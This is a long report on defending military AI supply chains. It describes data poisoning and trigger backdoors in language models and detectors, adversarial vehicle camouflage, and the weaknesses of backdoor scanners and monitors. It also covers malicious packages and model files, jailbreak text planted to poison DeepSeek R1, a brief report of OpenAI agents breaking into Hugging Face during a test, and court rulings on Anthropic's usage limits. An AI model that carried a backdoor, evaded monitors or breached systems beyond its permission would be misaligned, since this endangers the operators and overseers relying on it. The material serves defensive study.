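The main objection to these poisoning experiments is that the experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider can't ensure that the developer will collect a poisoned page or keep it after filtering, and can't rehearse the attack on the real model. The outsider may learn whether the attack worked only after the model's release, if at all. Some poisoned data has nevertheless passed developers' filters. Banerjee and Aarne also report that one outsider got poisoned text into a commercial model's training data.

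Other research suggests that the outsider could plant far more text than the attack requires. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. That 0.27% is roughly 1,700 times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model. A hundredth of that amount would still be more than enough, provided the developer's filters kept the text.

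Size therefore does not protect a model, but getting access is still a serious obstacle for an outsider, especially one who wants to affect a particular military system. Someone who works on fine-tuning has much easier access. An employee of the targeting cell's contractor, for example, could put a hundred poisoned pairs of reports and summaries directly into the training set. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltrating such contractors less than that of poisoning the web.

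### Backdoors in object detectors

Object detectors, the kind of model that marks possible targets in Maven, can also have backdoors. Researchers plant one by adding a visual trigger to some training images and changing their labels. In a 2017 experiment that Smith and Ingram describe, Gu and colleagues trained a model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a small yellow square on it.

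An enemy would struggle to get a secret phrase into a report on a classified network, but its soldiers can put a marked panel on a truck and park it where a drone will pass.

Physical tests have given mixed results. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), researchers used everyday objects as triggers to make three popular detectors overlook whatever carried them. They filmed up to 19 videos of real scenes and tested 11,800 frames. The backdoor worked about 100% of the time in most scenes, including some at long distance or from extreme camera angles. It also worked when the victim trained a poisoned pretrained model further. Military contractors may similarly adapt a detector that someone else built.

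*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) tested a trigger printed on a T-shirt and filmed with a smartphone. The attack generally worked better at short distances and narrow angles. A drone often views its targets from far away and from above, so a trigger designed for street-level cameras might fail.

### Patterns that deceive a detector without access to its training

An attacker with no access to a detector's training can still deceive it by changing how an object looks. The attacker uses software to search for a pattern that causes mistakes in detectors they can study, then tries the same pattern on the target. This often works because different models learn similar visual cues.

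In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers edited photographs to give vehicles new camouflage, then tested the images on detectors they had not used to design it. A standard measure of detection quality fell by at least 47.1%. To test the patterns on solid objects, the researchers projected them onto model vehicles on a whiteboard and photographed the results with a smartphone. Detectors became clearly less confident, but projecting patterns indoors is very different from painting them on vehicles exposed to rain and dust.

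*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a test of camouflage that was designed in a driving simulator, printed on matte film and wrapped around a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle. The attack succeeded between 66% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of detector, across various angles, distances and environmental conditions. The success rate was lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. In a separate test, camouflage designed for an SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus, so an army might not need a new pattern for every vehicle.

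Adversarial camouflage that works in simulation can perform poorly in the real world. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attributes the poor physical performance of earlier camouflage partly to unrealistic training images and partly to poor methods of applying the patterns. Its method uses more realistic images and patterns that can be printed for full-size vehicles. Smith and Ingram warn more generally that academic attacks often ignore operating conditions and may fail in the field.

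These success rates are also a poor guide to how many targets a detector would miss in use. A detector that misses a vehicle in 70% of separate images may still find it in a video, which gives it many frames to check. But if the misses all occur when the vehicle is seen from one direction, a drone approaching from that direction could miss it for the whole pass. Tests with scale models, clothing and phones are weak evidence about a full-size missile launcher seen through a drone's infrared camera. They do show that a detector with high accuracy on ordinary images can still fail against camouflage designed to fool it.

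### Auditing the data and testing behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne divide the search for tampering into data auditing and model auditing. Data auditors filter the training data for suspicious content and keep records of where it came from. Reading samples by hand is nearly useless for a large model. An auditor who read a million tokens (roughly eight novels) of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would have about a one in a thousand chance of coming across any of the 250 poisoned documents.

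Automated filters can read every training example, but they have to recognise what is wrong. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a believable summary that leaves out a launcher is much harder unless the filter compares it with the original report. Even a filter that caught every bad example might not be enough. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to give chosen responses to certain prompts without including either in the training data.

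Auditing works better on small datasets. The targeting cell's contractor could have two people compare each of several thousand reports with its summary, and ask a third to check any disagreement. These checks would not reveal a backdoor already in the general model the contractor started from.

Behavioural testing of a finished model may set off a backdoor by chance, because triggers aren't always exact. The models that leaked data misfired on up to 1.2% of ordinary queries when the trigger was a single word, and on at most 0.3% when it was longer. At 0.3%, a test with 5,000 ordinary queries would produce about 15 misfires. Evaluators would notice them only if they checked what the model did with its tools as well as what it wrote. Microsoft's researchers found that part of a trigger often activated a backdoor, and in some models a single token did. But an attacker can train a backdoor not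 to respond to inexact triggers. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking phrases rarely set off the backdoor.

### What the TrojAI programme found

Model auditors can also inspect the weights. The largest public test of this approach is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and government evaluators ran them on clean and poisoned models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

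Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and poisoned models. It is fast and doesn't require knowledge of the trigger, but it usually needs many reference models with the same design. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) evaluated its detector mainly in competition rounds that supplied at least 40 training models for each design. A military buyer with one copy of an unusual model would not have such a collection. The method is also less effective on large models, where a backdoor changes a smaller part of the model.

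In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input that reliably produces one particular error, then checks whether that input looks like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful method, though it takes more computing power and generally assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Teams' best AUC with it was between 0.86 and 0.93 on image classifiers, 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors, and 1.00 on language models. In a round on models that classify network traffic, it was only 0.71.

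These scores do not translate directly into false-alarm rates, which depend on how suspicious a model must look before the detector flags it. ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, correctly classified 94% of 594 models, about half of them poisoned, while older scanners averaged 61%. If it erred equally often on clean and poisoned models, it would flag about 6% of the clean ones. An armed force that scanned 1,000 models, one of them poisoned, would then have about 60 false alarms to investigate. ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds per model, whereas several older scanners needed about 50 hours. It assumes that the trigger is a patch, which is reasonable for physical objects.

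Some false alarms occur because a model has picked up a weakness by accident, for instance by learning that cows always stand on grass. An attacker could exploit such a weakness much as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural Trojans". A scanner that flags one has found a real problem but not evidence of sabotage, so an investigator who treated every alarm as proof of an attack would accuse innocent suppliers.

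The perfect score on language models also offers limited reassurance, because the competition's models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the attackers had trained them to respond to the trigger more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, performance in the worst case was roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had reduced the typical AUC by less than 0.05, so the effect varies. A weak backdoor could still be useful to an enemy whose trigger appears in hundreds of reports, because it needs to work only some of the time.

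Despite the high scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are "obsolete" because today's language models are so large and new triggers, such as abstract concepts, are so subtle. The programme did not test the largest models, so its results show only that detection succeeded on an easier problem.

### Scanners for language models

Newer scanners are designed to avoid assumptions about the trigger. BAIT, which a Purdue University team developed during TrojAI, searches instead for the attacker's chosen response. It tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. Its average AUC across 125 models was 0.98. BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response, such as a particular sentence of propaganda. It might miss a backdoor that omitted launchers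 from summaries, because the text would be different each time.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner for detecting backdoored models, which tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts a model with the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation, which can make the model repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious phrases for signs of a real trigger, which tends to draw most of the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable.

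Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In its announcement, it described the false-positive rate as "low" but gave no figure. The scanner requires the model's weights, so the Pentagon could not run it on a model available to it only through a company's online service. The scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. Insecure code is more varied, and on six models that wrote it after the trigger, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

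Other researchers tested the scanner's premise in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), using a backdoor triggered by any prompt that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. They had the model generate 512 pieces of text without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the trigger. Only one was related, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. More samples might have helped, but the result suggests that a scanner built to find memorised phrases can miss a trigger defined by a topic.

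### Monitoring a model in use

A defender who cannot be sure that a model is clean can monitor it while it runs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a fine-tuned model's weights to recognise suspicious activity, without needing examples of the attack. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares the model's output with the predictions of a smaller helper model. The helper usually predicts well on ordinary prompts, but a backdoor makes the main model produce output that the helper fails to predict. If the same attacker has poisoned both models, the helper may predict the malicious output too, and the monitor may not raise an alarm. A unit should therefore not take both models from the same supplier without checking them separately.

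In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris broke down the internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters into many separate features. Some features identified prompts containing a backdoor trigger almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so the results are evidence about how backdoors work, but the study did not test whether the method can find unknown ones. The features that best detected a trigger did not necessarily control the backdoored behaviour, so switching them off would not always stop the attack.

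The detectors differ in what they must know and in what their results measure.

| Detector | Must the defender know the trigger's form? | Other requirements | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Yes, it assumes a patch | Weights and a few clean images | 94% of 594 models classified correctly |
| BAIT | No | A fixed malicious response | Average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models |
| Microsoft's scanner | No, but it is best at finding fixed phrases | Weights; works best with a fixed response | Working triggers found in most of six insecure-code models |
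| *Watch the Weights* | No | Weights | 100% of triggered prompts flagged in a series of backdoored models, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary prompts |
| *SpecGuard* | No | A clean helper model | 0.0 to 0.3% of triggered prompts looked normal; false alarms mostly on short replies |
| *LLM Forensics* | Yes, the exact trigger | Access to internal activity | Near-perfect separation of triggered prompts |

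The figures for *Watch the Weights* and *SpecGuard* count prompts, whereas those for ODSCAN and BAIT count whole models, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, an assistant that handled 5,000 prompts a day in a busy headquarters would raise up to 50 false alarms, and staff might start to ignore them. Adjusting a monitor to raise fewer false alarms can make it useless. When researchers limited an earlier monitor to 2% false alarms on the models in *Watch the Weights*, it caught none of the triggered prompts in most cases and 21% at best.

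### Removing a backdoor

Once defenders suspect a backdoor, they can reject prompts that seem to contain the trigger, alter the input to break the trigger, or retrain the model. Reese and colleagues report some success with all three approaches but call complete removal an unsolved problem. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, a system that corrected the model's internal activity using 300 clean reference images reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96% or more. In another test, the attack still worked on 18% of triggered images when the reference images resembled the model's training data, and on 29% when they came from elsewhere. A military unit that bought a model without its training data could be less well protected, because it may not have similar images to use as references.

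Replacing the model with a trusted earlier copy may therefore be safer than repairing it, if the unit has such a copy and knows when the tampering happened. Smith and Ingram add that attackers who already have access to a network often have more practical options than the mathematical attacks researchers study. Such attackers could alter the model's file after the scan, slow the system down or flood it with false detections. Cryptographic checksums, which change if anyone alters a file, let a unit confirm that it is running the same model the scanner examined.

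## Recorded compromises of software, models, data and hardware

A checksum cannot detect a model file that was already malicious when the supplier released it, because it only confirms that the file has not changed. In several recorded compromises of the AI supply chain, attackers broke into a supplier, and its customers then installed the malicious component as a routine download. The best-documented cases are civilian, and the attackers mostly stole passwords or data. These cases are good evidence of which routes work, but much weaker evidence that anyone has used those routes to change what a model does.

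### Chips, boards and network equipment

Counterfeit electronics have reached the US military many times. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012) identified about 1,800 cases in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million suspect parts. According to the US Department of Justice, Florida businessman Onur Aksoy imported fake Cisco network devices from China and Hong Kong and sold them through online shops to hospitals, schools and the military. He kept selling them while customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022. A court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2024.

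To make a profit, the counterfeiters typically made old or cheap devices look like new, expensive ones, sometimes adding parts to defeat Cisco's authenticity checks. The devices might cause breakdowns in a data centre, but the case is not evidence that anyone hid a spying function in them.

The evidence for the best-known allegation of a hidden function is much weaker. In *The Big Hack* (2018), Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board for independent examination.

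Hidden functions in AI chips are technically possible. Smith and Ingram review research on malicious circuits that could corrupt a model or add a backdoor. They also describe how someone with physical access to a graphics processor copied a whole model from the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer. Both examples come from research rather than recorded attacks.

### Software packages and the LiteLLM attack of March 2026

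LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets an application send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. It often runs on machines that hold the passwords and access keys for those models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site from which programmers download Python software.

Five days before they compromised the Python package LiteLLM, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for flaws in their own software. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build system downloaded the newest version of Trivy every time it ran and did not check it. The malicious scanner stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of the package.

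According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user reported the malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the packages at 2 hours 32 minutes. By then, the packages had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. That figure overstates the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

The number of affected organisations is still uncertain. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, a post on the small security blog The CyberSec Guru, reports that in August 2026 two security firms analysed about 434,000 files that the attackers had apparently collected, and each linked them to roughly 2,500 organisations. The post rightly cautions that this is not a count of confirmed breaches. A stolen file may name a company without proving that anyone later entered its network.

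Attackers can sometimes compromise software without a supplier's credentials. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name "torchtriton", the name of a genuine component of the AI framework PyTorch. Smith and Ingram explain that the standard installation tool gave priority to the PyPI package, so people who asked for the genuine component received the malicious one, which sent their files and system details to the attacker.

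### Model files that run code

Hugging Face is the best-known public site for sharing models. In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models there. Researchers were still finding such files a year later, although developers had added protections. Smith and Ingram do not say how long the files had been available or how many people had loaded them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

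Model weights are only numbers, but many developers save models in a Python format called pickle, which stores the steps for rebuilding the model in memory. These steps can include running other code, and a computer carries them out when it loads the file. A malicious file can therefore start a program with the same access to data and networks as the person who opened it. A contractor that downloaded a model only to test it could lose the passwords to its own training data before the test began.

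Safer formats, such as safetensors, hold a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no code to run. Keras, a widely used AI library, introduced a safe mode that blocks code in model files, but Smith and Ingram found that it still loaded files from older versions without that protection.

Storing a model's weights in a safe format does not protect the other files in its repository. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that these can include separate code that runs when the model loads. An attacker can also supply a malicious adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering the original weights, so a unit that checked only the original weights would miss it.

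### Datasets and labelling firms

Mercor, an American company that hires specialists to help train models for firms including OpenAI and Anthropic, was a victim of the March LiteLLM attack. It said it was "one of the thousands of companies" affected, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. By 4 April, eleven days after the malicious release, The Next Web (2026) had reported that the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people might have leaked. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor indefinitely.

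The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that the company had not confirmed this. The reports describe data theft and do not allege that anyone altered a training set.

Theft from a labelling firm could still make later tampering easier. The Next Web reported that the breach may have exposed how AI companies choose their data and instruct their labellers. Someone who knew those rules could write poisoned examples that looked like ordinary work. If the contractor in the targeting-cell example lost its labelling guide, it would need to look for missing files and also check the training pairs that arrived after the theft.

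### The claim that planted text altered DeepSeek R1

The most direct public claim that an outsider poisoned a major commercial model dates from early 2025 and concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator had posted text in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The text was designed to make language models ignore their safety rules. He and a collaborator later reported that R1 responded to a short cue as the text instructed, and they concluded that DeepSeek had collected the text for training.

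This is plausible, since AI developers train on large amounts of public code and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor. But the evidence consists mainly of the model's replies, and DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data included the planted files. The replies could also have other causes. A chatbot with web search can find planted text when someone asks about it, and a model with weak safety training may follow such a cue without having encountered it in training.

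A stronger test would run the released weights on a computer with no internet connection. The tester would compare R1's response to the exact cue with its responses to similar invented cues, then repeat the comparison on a model trained before the text went online. If only R1 reacted, and only to the exact cue, training would be the likely cause. Without such evidence, the claim is a credible warning about public data but not a proven compromise.

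### Cloud services and agent tools

A compromised cloud provider can expose customers who have made no mistake. In May 2023, a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to the company's online email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) found that the group reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The intruders had access for about a month before the State Department noticed unusual activity in its logs. Microsoft never established how the intruders obtained the key. The breach exposed email, not AI models, but a forged login to a cloud account that hosts a model could let an intruder read the model's prompts or replace its files.

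Attackers have also gained access through the tools that run AI agents. In May 2026, LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool the company used to run agents. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that they noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a credential that gave control of all the company's code repositories.

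On 21 October, the attacker used that control to release another malicious version of LiteLLM. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models it could reach with stolen Amazon cloud logins. Wiz thought this fitted a known type of crime, in which thieves use AI services at the victim's expense. A military account would be worth more than free computing, although there is no sign that the attacker was looking for one.

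Add-ons for agents could spread an attack further. Many agent programs can install "skills", packages of instructions and code for a particular task, from a shared public collection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one malicious entry could reach every agent that installed skills automatically. The Pentagon's staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents, so an attacker could reach many of them through a shared collection if GenAI.mil allowed one. In August 2026 Cheri Benedict, a White House adviser on supply-chain security, said the government was "still figuring that out" when asked about threats from autonomous agents, according to FedScoop's *‘Ruthless prioritization’ needed in face of AI threats, says White House official*.

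### Whether attackers have backdoored a military model

No armed force appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoor in a model it had fielded, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. An armed force that found one would have good reason to keep it secret, to hide the weakness and avoid warning the attacker. It might also never find one, because the effects of a backdoor, such as a launcher missing from a summary, could look like ordinary mistakes.

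Even crude attacks on civilian users can escape notice. Security researchers discovered the March LiteLLM malware because a programming error made it start endless copies of itself and crash the host machine. "We got lucky," the security company Trend Micro wrote in *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. When Martin reported on the October attack five days after it happened, tens of thousands of downloads had led to no publicly confirmed victim. A single altered model on a classified network could therefore leave no public trace.

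A widespread backdoor that caused frequent errors would probably have come to light through accidents, leaks or complaints from operators. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against crude sabotage of many systems, but weaker evidence against a backdoor in a single system that activates only under rare conditions.

### What each defence can prevent

The main defences address different failures, and a buyer who adopts only one of them leaves the others open.

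| Defence | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Malicious code runs when someone loads a model | The weights contain a backdoor, or nearby files contain code |
| Cryptographic signing | Someone alters a file after the supplier signs it | The file was malicious before signing |
| Provenance record | A component has no known origin or bypassed the supplier's normal release process | An attacker uses the normal process |
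| AI bill of materials | Nobody knows which systems contain a compromised component | Nobody yet suspects the component |
| Isolated build | One infected tool steals the supplier's publishing credentials | An attacker gains control of the whole build system |
| Acceptance testing | A buyer installs a model with visible faults or malware | The test does not include the trigger |

An isolated build would have interrupted the March attack. LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner where it could read publishing credentials it did not need. If the company had scanned its code on one machine and published from another, the malicious scanner could have stolen much less.

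A provenance record could also have exposed the March releases, because the attackers uploaded them directly instead of through LiteLLM's usual build process. PyPI now lets suppliers attach a digital statement of how they published a package, and a customer's software can reject a release that lacks the usual statement. This helps only if the supplier normally provides such statements and the customer checks them.

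In acceptance testing, the buyer tries a component before relying on it. Smith and Ingram advise testing a new model in an isolated environment, where malware can't reach real passwords. Testers can then look for unexpected files and network connections as well as wrong answers. Because such tests can easily miss a backdoor, a buyer would also need to scan the model's weights.

### A valid signature on a malicious release

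A supplier signs a file by calculating a short digital fingerprint of it and processing the fingerprint with a secret key. A customer uses the matching public key to check that the supplier signed the file and that it has not changed since. The check does not show whether the file was safe when the supplier signed it.

LiteLLM was compromised a second time in October, even though it had rebuilt its release system after March. The new system had isolated security tests, separate repositories for testing and release, and publishing credentials that expired quickly. The company had also begun signing its release images, the ready-to-run copies of the program, so that users could "independently verify they came from us", as its chief executive, Dholakia, wrote in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. The attacker controlled the company's repositories and used the new release system. LiteLLM (2026)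 acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

A customer who checked the signature would have correctly confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM, and might have installed it with more confidence. The provenance record would have helped little, because this time the release had followed the normal route. Separating the testing and release repositories also offers little protection against someone with a credential that controls both.

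LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and has since stopped storing a permanent one. That makes the key harder to steal but would not stop an attacker who took over the signing system again.

Waiting before installing a new release protects customers without relying on the supplier's security. PyPI recommends a "cooldown" of, for example, three days. PyPI or the supplier withdrew the March and October releases within hours, so a customer with a three-day delay would have avoided them. The Pentagon could fit such a delay within its 30-day target for new models. However, urgent security fixes need an exception, and attackers could try to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix. The delay also depends on someone else installing the release first and noticing a problem, so it would do little for a component used only by the military.

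A customer can also fix the exact versions and checksums of everything it installs, so that it does not take new releases automatically. LiteLLM's ready-made image was unaffected in March because it used a fixed list of components, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations that day took whatever version was newest.

### Tracing and recalling a component

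When a supplier or registry discovers a compromise, it blocks further downloads and then publishes the affected version numbers. The public advisory for the March attack, reproduced by the security site Openwall (2026), appeared at 16:15 Greenwich time. NHS England reported that the original upload occurred at 10:39, so customers who relied on the advisory learned of the problem about five and a half hours after the upload. An advisory in a standard format lets software compare the affected versions with a customer's own records.

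Those records are the reason to keep an AI bill of materials. A program can contain LiteLLM because another package requires it, and the program's owner may never have heard of it. The bill has to include these indirect components, with exact versions and checksums. For a model, it should also name the original model, any adapters and the data used for further training.

This knowledge helped LiteLLM respond to a different attack in 2026. On 11 May, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one that programmers use to connect to models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its customers that they were safe because its software connects directly to Mistral's service without that package. A supplier without a list of its components would have had to search its code before answering.

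The FBI warned in July 2026 that credentials stolen in the campaign could remain useful long after victims had deleted the malware. The CyberSec Guru advises victims to identify and replace every credential that the infected machine could reach, and to search old logs for signs that someone used them. Temporary build machines may no longer exist, so investigators may have to rely on installation logs and saved copies of finished software.

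Recalling a model takes more work. If the general model behind the targeting cell's assistant had a backdoor, the contractor's version and every compressed copy on a drone could have inherited it. The integrator would have to find all these copies, return to a trusted original and repeat the further training. Staff would also need to decide which past summaries to recheck.

On a classified network with no internet connection, malware that steals passwords may have no way to send them out, and LiteLLM addressed its October warning to people who had installed the package on internet-connected computers. Sabotage can still work on a disconnected network, because a model with altered weights can produce false summaries there. A disconnected unit may also learn of a recall late, and someone has to deliver the clean replacement by hand.

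### Systems that share one model

Many seemingly separate military programs may use the same base model, a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, warns that a compromise in the AI supply chain can create "common-mode risk", the risk that otherwise independent organisations fail for the same reason.

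If two detectors each miss 2% of missile launchers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same launcher only 0.04% of the time. If the detectors come from the same backdoored model, both may miss every launcher that carries the trigger. An operator who used one to check the other would see them agree and could become more confident in a wrong answer. The backdoor can survive even if the models are later trained for different tasks.

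Buying models from several companies reduces this risk, as long as the models do not depend on the same components elsewhere. An office could use three companies' models but reach all of them through LiteLLM. A malicious release of LiteLLM could then expose the access keys for all three, even if the models shared no weights. A useful bill of materials would therefore let officials search across programmes for shared models, libraries and cloud accounts.

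Each additional model gives testers more work, and a force with few testers may be safer with two models it has checked thoroughly than with ten it has barely checked. A single shared model is also quicker to replace everywhere once someone finds a problem. The case for a second model is strongest in targeting, where a matching error could kill people, and where a unit needs something to use while the first model is offline, whether because an attacker has compromised it or because its supplier has withdrawn it.

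## Court rulings on whether a supplier's own restrictions are a security risk

A supplier that nobody has compromised can still limit what a military model does, by training it to refuse some tasks, forbidding those tasks in the contract, or no longer supplying the model. In 2026 two American courts considered whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a security risk for openly restricting the military's use of Claude. They reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

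### The two restrictions and the Pentagon's ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy let the military use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

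In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth's January memorandum then required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

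On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

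### An "adversary" or "any person"

Hegseth issued two designations on the same day, one under each statute. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the procurement law behind the second designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places. The National Law Review compares the two statutes' definitions, whose wording turned out to be decisive.

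| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Effect on Anthropic | Exclusion from national security systems | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |
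| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does the statute require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Michael had argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in section 3252. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument, holding that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts and hacks, so it does not cover contract terms that a company states openly. The government also argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but Lin found nothing in the record to support that inference.

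The Pentagon had also skipped required safeguards. The statute allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the Secretary must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that no such measures were available but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

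Lin also concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. A week before the designation, Hegseth had considered using a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

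The government replied that it would have broken off talks if it had wanted to punish speech. This is reasonable, since the Pentagon might have believed that a contract without the two restrictions would remove the danger. But the government's lawyers also told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, and the continued talks are harder to explain.

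Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. It can still choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order did not decide who was right. The judges acknowledged that they had found hardly any precedent on the questions, as quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

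In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. They read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, Anthropic had manipulated the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the California court had reasonably found no hostile motive, but held that section 4713 did not require one.

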